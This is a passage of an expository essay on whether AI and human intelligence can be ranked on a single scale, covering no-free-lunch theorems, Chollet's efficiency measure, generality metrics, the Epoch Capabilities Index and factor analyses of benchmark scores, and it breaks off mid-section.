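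These proofs show that the theory of computation can't supply the weights on its own, since nothing in it rules out the absurd weightings the proofs rely on. They don't show that sensible weightings disagree very much. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to an earlier step, basing the measure on Occam's razor. Even a person who always prefers simple hypotheses might not agree that success in simple worlds should count for more.

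System A dominates system B in the table, so it ranks higher on any weights. But Leike and Hutter also show that no agent dominates another across the set of all computable environments. If one agent dominated another, the two would have to act differently at some point. Some environment gives full reward forever to any agent that makes the second agent's choice at that point, and nothing to any agent that makes the first's. The second agent does better there, so the first doesn't dominate it. Similarly, A would no longer dominate B if the table included a fourth task that rewarded B's mistakes. One system can still dominate another on the tasks people care about, but someone has to choose which tasks those are.

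### What no-free-lunch theorems add

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s can seem to rule out any general ranking. The best known, due to David Wolpert, concerns programs that learn to label examples. It implies that all such programs have the same average accuracy on new examples when every possible problem is given equal weight.

Suppose, for example, that a learner has to label two new pictures as cat or not cat. There are four possible answer keys. Whatever the learner answers, it gets both right on one key, one right on two keys, and none right on the last. So even a brilliant learner averages 50% across the four keys, the same as one that guesses at random.

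Critics have argued from this theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight all environments equally. Equal weighting is also a strange assumption. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that, under this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

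The average is odd because nearly all possible datasets are patternless, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Of all the strings of a given length, fewer than one in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than itself. Real data are highly compressible, and a learner that expects simple patterns can exploit this in many fields. In one experiment, the researchers rearranged tables of data from unrelated fields into images and gave them to neural networks designed for vision. The networks learned the tables even though they had no spatial structure to use, and did so in such a compressible form that the researchers could guarantee much of the networks' accuracy on new cases.

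So the theorems allow one system to be good at most of the problems it will meet. But they imply that anyone who ranks learners by average performance is assuming something about which problems matter or occur. It is reasonable to favor simple problems, but a great many weightings do that, and a three-bit disagreement was enough to reverse the ranking of A and C.

In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly, partly over this point. LeCun denied that general intelligence exists, and Hassabis answered that he was confusing it with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" but accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem constrains any finite system in practice. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*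 (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, asks whether humans are truly general and urges AI developers to pursue specialised systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important. Hassabis's distinction answers the theorem well, because a general system has to succeed across a wide range of problems, not all conceivable ones. But two systems can both be general in his sense and still be as hard to rank as A and C.

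### The case against a single number

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no set of weights is privileged. They imagine a team that divides all cognitive work into types of task, gives each type a weight, measures a system on every type and combines the results, perhaps with a rule that gross incompetence at an important task lowers the total. If this team gave the system a score of 3.56, another team could start with equally plausible categories and weights and get a very different number, and neither number would be more correct than the other.

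Dividing up the tasks is as much of a problem as weighting them, because even equal weights can give different results when the tasks are divided differently. Suppose a tester replaces task 1 with eight nearly identical versions, on which A and C get the same marks as before. There are now ten tasks, and equal weights put C ahead by 8.8 to 8.7, although neither system has changed. To avoid this, the tester would need to know which tasks count as the same task, and the goals and environments themselves don't determine that.

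Using humans as the yardstick would avoid an arbitrary choice only if there were a good reason to prefer them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at spelling. Humans can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or between the stars. Any list of important tasks that people draw up is likely to contain mostly things people do.

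The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, uses the term "savant system" for an AI that is superhuman at some things and far below human level at others. She includes chatbots built on language models, which range much more widely than a chess program but have struggled with things as basic as counting. Schneider warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent may miss what is happening. Her warning doesn't depend on rejecting a single scale, because even if intelligence were a single quantity, a system could pass the human level with a quite different mixture of strengths, just as two hikers can pass the three-quarter mark of a mountain on different paths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

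Chilson and Schwitzgebel call minds like ours familiar intelligence and minds with an unfamiliar pattern of abilities strange intelligence. A strange intelligence should also make mistakes that seem strange to us. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition network mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 indicated that the networks respond consistently to image features that people can't see, though some critics have taken such errors as proof that the networks understand nothing. Humans also fail in bizarre ways, as with optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel infer that failing at one task, however silly the failure looks, doesn't refute a system's general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test isn't enough to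 establish general intelligence.

This inference seems right, but it has less to do with a single scale than they suggest. They think that if intelligence were linear, one egregious mistake would be enough to place a system far below us. That would follow if the scale were like a ladder, where success at a hard task guarantees success at every easier one, but not if it were made from averages, since an excellent pupil can misspell an easy word and keep her mark. How often a system fails also matters. A system that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle once in a million photographs has a blind spot, while one that does it every third time is bad at recognising strawberries.

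The argument about weights is strong against an exact score but weaker against a ranking. People who disagree about the right weights may still agree on limits to them. We can then rank one mind above another if it scores higher under every weighting within those limits, and leave other pairs unranked. For example, A beats C whenever task 1 gets less than two-thirds of the total weight, however the rest is split between tasks 2 and 3. Cost-of-living comparisons work similarly. They depend on the basket of goods, and no basket is uniquely correct, but Zurich is more expensive than Delhi for any basket an ordinary household would buy.

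### When the weights matter

Reasonable choices of weights produce different rankings more often when abilities are weakly correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that a linear scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak, and they cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human abilities correlate poorly. The positive manifold is evidence against Gardner's view for the abilities that psychologists usually test, but standard tests leave out much that Chilson and Schwitzgebel would include, such as gripping with five fingers or making sense of a cluttered room.

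We can calculate how much the correlations matter. Take ten tests, each with a variance of 1, and let every pair correlate at r. One evaluator adds up the first five tests and ignores the rest, while another adds up only the last five. Each of the first five tests forms a pair with each of the last five, so there are 25 pairs between the two sums, and together they contribute a covariance of 25r. Each sum has a variance of 5 + 20r. The correlation between the two evaluators' totals is therefore

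25r / (5 + 20r) = 5r / (1 + 4r).

If every pair of tests correlates at 0.8, the two totals correlate at 0.95, even though the evaluators share no tests. The correlation between the totals falls to 0.36 if every pair of tests correlates at only 0.1.

Few disagreements are this extreme. Two evaluators might both use all ten tests, with one giving double weight to the first five and the other to the last five. The table shows the correlation between their totals in each case. The percentages show how often they would put two randomly chosen systems in the same order if scores follow a bell curve. They would agree 50% of the time by chance.

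| Correlation between any two tests | Each evaluator uses a different half | Each evaluator doubles a different half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 (62%) | 0.90 (86%) |
| 0.5 | 0.83 (81%) | 0.98 (94%) |
| 0.8 | 0.95 (90%) | 0.99 (97%) |

Moderate disagreements about weights change a ranking little even when abilities are only loosely related, but ignoring half of the abilities changes it a lot unless they are closely related. A defender of a single scale can therefore admit that no weights are uniquely correct and still say that the choice seldom changes the order. How strongly the scores of AI models correlate is an empirical question.

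However, the calculation describes typical pairs from one population, and a system built in a new way may not share that population's pattern. A developer can also train a model for an evaluator's tests, which raises the total without raising other abilities as much. If the ten tests omit a whole class of abilities, agreement among evaluators who use them will not reveal the omission.

A purpose can justify a choice of weights better than correlations can. A firm that spends nine-tenths of its work on task 1 has a strong reason to use weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and it should choose C. Dhar and colleagues similarly ask evaluators to specify a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of testing, without assuming that a permanent core of tasks reveals intelligence. The sample can change as people find new uses for the models.

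A purpose can also supply a common unit for different tasks. Adding up scores assumes that a point on one task is worth the same as a point on another, so doubling the marks available for task 1 doubles its weight. A firm can avoid this by measuring every task in hours saved or money earned. The total isn't arbitrary, but it measures usefulness to that firm. Another firm, with different work, could correctly rank the same two systems in the opposite order.

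### Chollet's measure of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. He considers skill itself only the output of intelligence, and a developer can produce almost any amount of it at a given task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice. His measure therefore takes account of the system's priors (what it knows or can do from the start), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from anything it was ready for.

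Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it. A test of ordinary chess would not reveal this difference. On Chollet's measure, a player who reaches a good standard at the new game after 50 practice games is more intelligent than one who needs 50,000, if both started with equal knowledge.

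Learning quickly raises an agent's score somewhat under Legg and Hutter's formula, because a slow learner misses reward while it learns. They refused to give credit for using less computing power, arguing that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Chollet's measure of efficiency mainly concerns experience and prior knowledge rather than computing power, so the rat example is not an objection to it.

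Chollet put the idea into practice with the ARC-AGI benchmarks, sets of abstract puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memory or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

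Chollet's measure of efficiency also requires weights. He defines efficiency over a "scope of tasks" and holds that intelligence is always relative to such a scope. One person may learn languages very quickly and instruments slowly, and another the reverse, so ranking them as learners requires deciding how much languages and instruments count. Chollet takes human intelligence as the standard for general AI and would give machines and people similar priors. That is reasonable for someone who wants humanlike AI, but it is still a choice. Ranking by efficiency also gives different results from ranking by capability. A model that can do thousands of jobs after enormous training may be more capable than a person but a much less efficient learner.

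### Separating generality from capability

In 2021 the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed ordering tasks by difficulty instead of weighting them one by one. Dhar and colleagues based their measure of generality on this work, but the 2021 formula avoids the odd result in which a model scored lower for solving harder tasks as well as easy ones.

Let ψ(h) again be a system's success rate on tasks of difficulty h. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use "capability" in a narrow sense, for the area under this curve, Ψ. They combine it with a second quantity, M, to get the spread S and the generality Γ:

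Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh,  M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh,  S² = 2M − Ψ²,  Γ = 1/S

Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder. Its capability is 4 and M is 8, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. A second system solves half the tasks at every level up to difficulty 8. Its capability is also 4, but M is 16, so its spread is 4 and its generality is 0.25. A third system solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder. Its capability is only 1, but its generality is also infinite. A system can therefore be general without being very capable, as a simple household assistant might be.

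If two systems both have maximum generality, the one with the higher capability solves everything the other solves, so it dominates or ties with the other. All such systems could therefore be ranked on a single scale without choosing any weights. The remaining question is how close real systems come to maximum generality.

*Universal Intelligence* describes the C-Test, which Hernández-Orallo had devised earlier. The test uses letter series graded by a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity that also accounts for running time. An easy item is a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which interleaves two series and continues with g. In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared results from 48 people and 12 computer programs. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet solved some difficult series but missed simple ones of other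 kinds, so they were highly capable but less general than most of the people.

The team also gave 23 mazes to 496 people. No single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance, so by the usual standard of mental testing there was almost no general factor. Yet some people were very general in the new sense, meaning that they consistently solved the easier mazes and failed only on the harder ones. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated. About 13% of the participants did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones, perhaps because they used a strategy that suited only some layouts.

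All these results depend on how tasks are ordered by difficulty. Researchers can base the order on features of the task, such as the size of a maze, or on how many other test-takers fail it. Using failure rates ties the measure to a population again, while using task features requires someone to decide which ones make a task hard. An order computed from task features worked fairly well for people solving letter series. It is much less clear that one order could work for both people and very different kinds of minds. A calculator can easily multiply two twenty-digit numbers, and a child can easily pick out a friend in a crowd. If each does poorly at the other's task, ranking the two tasks by difficulty favours either the calculator or the child.

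## How well does one number describe AI models, and why?

A single number predicts an AI model's scores on most benchmarks fairly well. The research group Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind it. The method is meant to compare models released years apart, which often have no benchmark in common because benchmarks go out of date quickly. A test that separated last year's models may be so easy for this year's that they all get nearly full marks.

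### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. An S-shaped curve turns these into a predicted score:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises as capability passes that point. The slope is steep when the questions are similarly hard and shallow when they range from easy to very hard.

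Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. WinoGrande, a test of common sense about the meaning of sentences, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's predicted score is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(−1.6)), or 83%. The table adds GPT-5 and two imaginary benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0 | 1 | 83% | 93% |
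| Imaginary, harder | 2 | 1 | 40% | 66% |
| Imaginary, harder and steeper | 2 | 3 | 23% | 88% |

The same gap in capability changes scores by 10 percentage points on WinoGrande and by more than 60 on the last benchmark. One model can also score very differently on two tests of the same subject. According to Epoch AI, a version of GPT-5 mini solved 78% of a set of mathematics competition problems and 19% of FrontierMath, a much harder set. In the formula, that difference comes from the difficulty of the problems, so one capability value can account for both scores.

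A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues gave it 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. The missing scores are tolerable because different models' sets of tests overlap. If models P and Q have no test in common, but each shares some tests with model R, the program can compare P with Q through R.

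The current index uses a more elaborate version of this method. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a combination of Bayesian statistics, which builds uncertainty into the results, and item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks and scores only models with results on at least four. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. New results can shift the scores of older models because the program fits all the results together.

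### Are the points equally spaced?

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In other words, it claims that the index is an interval scale. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as in Celsius, because the predictions stay the same if we add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if we double every capability and difficulty and halve the slopes.

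The equal spacing comes from assuming an S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, a model whose capability rises from 0 to 1 goes from 50% to 73%, and one whose capability rises from 1 to 2 goes from 73% to 88%. On the curve, these are equal gains in capability. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which would make the second gain only about two-thirds as large as the first. The straight line fitted the data about as well as the curve, so the scores give little reason to prefer either spacing.

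The index correlates with at least one outside measure. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model can complete it at a given success rate. Among the models Ho and colleagues compared, a linear fit on the index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. A fixed gain on the index therefore corresponds roughly to multiplying the time horizon by a fixed factor. This is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't settle whether equal gains on the index are equal gains in capability, since someone could just as well treat each extra hour of time horizon as an equal gain.

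### How much the index misses

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variance in models' results. Its typical error across all the data was about 10 percentage points. Some of the errors were systematic. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

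Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability isn't really one number, but say they chose the simplest formula to see whether it would be informative. They also note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index, much as replacing task 1 with eight near-copies changed the ranking of systems A and C.

The choice among existing benchmarks has only a modest effect on the results. Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the index 100 times. In 95% of the refits, the best models' estimated pace of progress was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 when every benchmark was included. The researchers also compared benchmarks whose results AI companies publicise with benchmarks whose results they don't publicise. Models did only 0.12 units better on the publicised ones, which is less than three months' progress, and the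 difference could easily have been chance.

Randomly dropping benchmarks from an index can't show how adding missing ones would change the results. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to build a separate cybersecurity index. A model could therefore become much better at breaking into computers while its general score hardly changed.

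### One factor, three or eight?

The index works because benchmarks rank models in largely the same order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same models, ignoring the sizes of the gaps between them. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. If ten benchmarks all correlated with each other at about 0.73, two evaluators who each used a different half of them would order two randomly chosen models the same way nearly nine times out of ten.

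A random pair, however, may include models released years apart. Epoch AI warns that almost any benchmark will rank such models in a similar order, which raises the correlations. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and any sensible test would rank the newer model higher. People who consult an index usually want to choose between models released within a few months of each other, and benchmarks rank those less consistently.

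Factor analysis gives similar results. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 language models on 12 benchmarks and, as Krakauer reports, found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because the models' results resembled acquired knowledge and gave little evidence of fluid reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found one general factor in an analysis of 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

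Other researchers have found more factors. Ryan Burnell and colleagues reported three in 2023, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, and Maimon and colleagues reported eight in 2025. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the number of factors depends on the rule researchers use to decide which ones to keep.

The simplest rule, named after the psychologist Henry Kaiser, keeps every component whose eigenvalue is greater than 1, the variance of a single standardized test. Suppose there are three mathematics benchmarks and three coding benchmarks. Benchmarks in the same subject correlate at 0.8, and those in different subjects at 0.5. The largest eigenvalue is 4.1, the next is 1.1 and the other four are 0.2 each, so Kaiser's rule keeps two components. If the correlation between subjects rises to 0.55, the first two eigenvalues become 4.25 and 0.95, and the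 rule keeps only one. An analyst using this rule would therefore report two abilities in the first case and a single general ability in the second, even though the models hardly differ.

Kaiser's rule can also keep components that reflect only noise. The eigenvalues always average 1, so even meaningless scores will produce some above 1. In parallel analysis, a stricter method, the analyst shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys any real relationship between benchmarks. The analyst repeats this thousands of times and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the corresponding eigenvalues from the shuffled scores. Krakauer applied both rules to nine models on six benchmarks. The second component's eigenvalue was 1.49, which was enough for Kaiser's rule but below the 1.92 that parallel analysis required.

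With more models, chance produces smaller eigenvalues, so a large study can detect minor factors that a small one would have to discard. More varied benchmarks can also produce more factors. Separate factors can coexist with a general one, as Thurstone's did. For ranking models, the number of factors matters less than how much variance the first one leaves unexplained.

As with the mouse and human batteries, the first component's share of the variance depends partly on the number of tests. Krakauer's first component accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks, as it would if every pair of benchmarks correlated at about 0.88. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance in a larger and more varied collection, which corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.5. The human figure of 40%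 to 60% is similar and also comes from long, varied batteries. The claim that AI models have a much stronger general factor than people is therefore based mainly on short lists of benchmarks.

### "Claudiness" and the two explanations

Epoch AI's analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It filled in each missing score from the five most similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only borderline significant under parallel analysis, but its weights had a recognisable pattern, positive for benchmarks on which a model operates a computer or does simulated office work and negative for two visual benchmarks and the hardest level of FrontierMath.

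The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore named the component "Claudiness" and took it as a sign that Anthropic had focused on making its models good at coding and other practical work.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which models' scores would rise together. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities that developers have to work on individually, and the scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of them. Similarly, a hospital may be good at both heart surgery and eye surgery because one excellent training method helps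 all its surgeons, or because it is rich enough to hire well in both departments.

Benchmark scores look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds, just as a common cause and mutual help during growth could produce the same table of human test scores. In the deep world, a model's general score should predict its performance even on a task that no developer has prepared for, whereas in the contingent world the score summarises past spending, and even a top-ranked model may do badly on such a task.

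Some episodes in the history of AI fit each description. The Go program AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to continue ordinary text and then outdid specialised programs on many language tasks without being trained for each one. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's success at coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, but that is also uncertain, since training on one kind of task might still improve others.

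The evidence from Claudiness is weak for another reason. People with the same g also differ in their broad abilities, and this doesn't refute g. A deep ability could account for most of a model's performance, while extra training adds modest specialities. Claudiness counts against a pure version of the deep world, in which developers can only raise a single ability, but few people would defend that version.

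Later results confirm that the specialities exist. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude do better on software benchmarks than their general scores predict, and Claude models tend to do worse on mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of their general scores. We can't tell from the scores whether any narrowing came from Anthropic spending more on mathematics, which would fit the contingent world, or was a side effect of other improvements, which would fit the deep one.

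Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that can't have been in their training data, and checking whether their scores track general capability. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Developers could run a more direct test by training copies of one model on different subjects and measuring how much each copy improves at the subjects it wasn't trained on.

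The overlap theory of human intelligence suggests a third explanation. Almost every benchmark requires a model to read a question, follow instructions and keep track of several facts. A model that gets better at these skills will score higher on tests of law, chemistry and programming, even if it has learned none of those subjects. The general factor would then help predict performance on new tasks that need the same skills, but not on tasks that need quite different ones.

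### Release dates and model size

Two abilities can also correlate just because newer models are better at both. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time. Release date accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and 72% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). If the two benchmarks had nothing in common except these trends, their scores would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58.

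When Krakauer removed the trends from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, all ten correlations remained positive, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So models that score higher than their contemporaries on one benchmark tend to score higher on the others too, and progress over time accounts for only part of the general factor.

Size could explain much of the remainder, since developers release large and small models at about the same time. A language model's size is its number of parameters, the connections that training adjusts. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that factor analysis, which psychologists developed for people, goes wrong when it ignores size. The general factor it finds in language models may mostly reflect size.

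Kearns used results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, to build a statistical model with three levels. In this model, a language model's size influences its capabilities, and its scores depend on those capabilities and on measurement error. With size accounted for in this way, the dominant factor disappeared. The statistical model fitted the scores better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise needless complexity. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws, which are formulas for how performance improves with size, data and computing power.

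For comparison, older pupils in a primary school read better and run faster, so reading and running correlate. Among pupils of the same age, most of the correlation should disappear. We would conclude that reading and running do not depend on a common faculty, even though older pupils are better at both.

Larger models do perform better across many tasks, and Kearns's result doesn't show otherwise. A developer who can improve nearly everything by building a larger model has something like the single lever of the deep world. But larger models usually also learn from more text on every subject, so size may combine many separate improvements. Kearns's result matters more for comparisons between models of similar size. If no dominant factor remains among them, a single ranking will depend much more on which abilities the evaluator emphasizes.

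It is unclear how far this applies to the most advanced commercial models. Developers often keep the sizes of these models secret, and newer training methods can raise capability without adding parameters. Repeating Kearns's analysis on the models at the top of the ECI would require their parameter counts, and probably measures of their training data and computing power.

### Has the general factor weakened?

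In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in 2023 and early 2024, then declined as developers began to specialise. He grouped the models into four periods and analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
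| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last figure in the fall from 92% to 64% is almost uninformative because it is based on only four models. Four models allow at most three components, so the first must account for at least a third of the variance. If four models had purely random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would typically account for about 60%. The observed 64% is therefore roughly what we would expect from unrelated benchmarks, but with so few models, strongly related benchmarks could produce it too.

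Krakauer also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for this period, which is too large. The eigenvalues for four benchmarks must add up to 4, and the first component, with 64% of the variance, takes 2.56, leaving at most 1.44. The mistake seems to come from dividing by three instead of four, and correcting it gives 1.41. Random scores for four models would produce three eigenvalues averaging 1.33, so 1.41 gives little reason to infer a second ability. Krakauer calls the two-factor result descriptive and says that parallel analysis can't test it.

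The fall from 92% to 80% between the middle periods (92% to 77% on five benchmarks) has better support, because each period includes seven or eight models. In both periods the first component was well above what shuffled scores produced, so a general factor clearly existed. It is less certain that the factor weakened, because one unusual model out of seven can change the percentages considerably. The benchmarks were also becoming too easy. When most models score near the maximum, the differences between them are small, and errors in the test or luck on a few questions account for more of those differences.

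When Krakauer pooled the periods and added models one at a time, the first component's share stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. Pooling hides specialisation because it includes so much progress over time, so this result doesn't refute a decline either. But anyone comparing a 2023 model with a 2025 model on these four tests could use a single number and lose little information.

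Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation comes from the correlations that remain after he removes the first component. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he infers that models which gain in one ability lose in another. But removing the first component produces negative correlations by itself. When five tests all correlate equally, the component is their average, and each model's deviations from its own average must add up to zero, so a model that scores above its own average on one test must score below it on others. The expected correlation between these deviations is −1/4, almost exactly what Krakauer found, even if no ability comes at another's expense.

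The exceptions to this pattern were competition mathematics and graduate science, which remained positively correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming, at 0.53. Each pair apparently shares something beyond general capability, as Latin grammar and Latin translation did for Spearman's pupils. Krakauer's data therefore support modest groups of related abilities under a strong general factor. They are compatible with growing specialisation but don't establish a collapse.

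### What a tie can hide

An overall score can hide which model is better at a particular kind of task, as Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software show. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect of a model with a general score of 170. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a general score of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general score, 164, but a higher software score, 167.

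Small leads on the general index are also unreliable. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 a score of 166, two points above Lee's figure, so a two-point lead can evidently depend on which results Epoch AI has collected so far.

Some weaknesses don't show up in subject scores. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted tests that psychologists use to examine patients, including one in which a player searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes unnecessarily. Scores on these tests correlated positively with scores on general benchmarks, but the tests also revealed particular failings. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as an image, and 0.99 when it also received a description in words that added no information about where the tokens were. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on an easy version, but its scores varied so much across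 three identical runs (a standard deviation of 0.38) that the average is a poor guide to how it will do on any one attempt.

The clearest example comes from Epoch AI's own work. In October 2026 its staff gave six models 11 tasks from their jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the following month on two newer models that were roughly tied at the top of the ECI. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch AI's work, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. None of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

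The index's margin of error allows for gaps of about 17 points, so a gap of that size does not discredit it. If its predictions for a single benchmark are typically wrong by 10 points, and the errors for two models are independent, two models tied on the index will typically differ by about 14 points on that benchmark. The gap is also unlikely to come from one odd result. If the second round also had 11 tasks, an average lead of 17 points would add up to 187 points, more than a model could gain on any single task.

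The order in which models rank can also reverse from one kind of work to another. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on this benchmark, ahead of Fable 5.2, although they judged Astra bad at software engineering. The two models tie on the ECI, so an employer choosing between them would learn little from that score and would do better to try both on its own work.

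## Can people and AI systems be placed on the same scale?

Tasks that are easy for people are often hard for AI models, and vice versa. On VPCT, a test of simple visual physics, three volunteers averaged 99.9%. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, people who had or were pursuing doctorates in other fields scored 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Many models have done well on GPQA Diamond but badly on VPCT.

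No single ranking of the two benchmarks by difficulty fits both patterns of scores. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a test-taker scores above 50% on a benchmark only if its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. The human scores put people's capability above the difficulty of VPCT and below that of GPQA Diamond, so GPQA Diamond must be harder. A model with the reverse pattern would imply that VPCT is harder. Changing the capabilities or the slopes can't remove the contradiction.

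The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab met this problem when it added human results to the one-dimensional scale to make the scores easier to interpret, since a capability of 2.54 means little on its own. It sorted people into nine tiers, including average humans, skilled generalists, domain experts and committees of experts. It left out eight benchmarks that people find easy so that everyone would fit on one line. This avoids the contradiction by discarding much of the evidence for it. In September 2026 the lab published a version that has four abilities and keeps those benchmarks.

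### Four abilities instead of one

In the new version, each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty d and four loadings, a₁ to a₄, which are never negative and determine how much each ability counts. The abilities combine into a weighted sum, and an S-shaped curve turns that sum into a predicted score:

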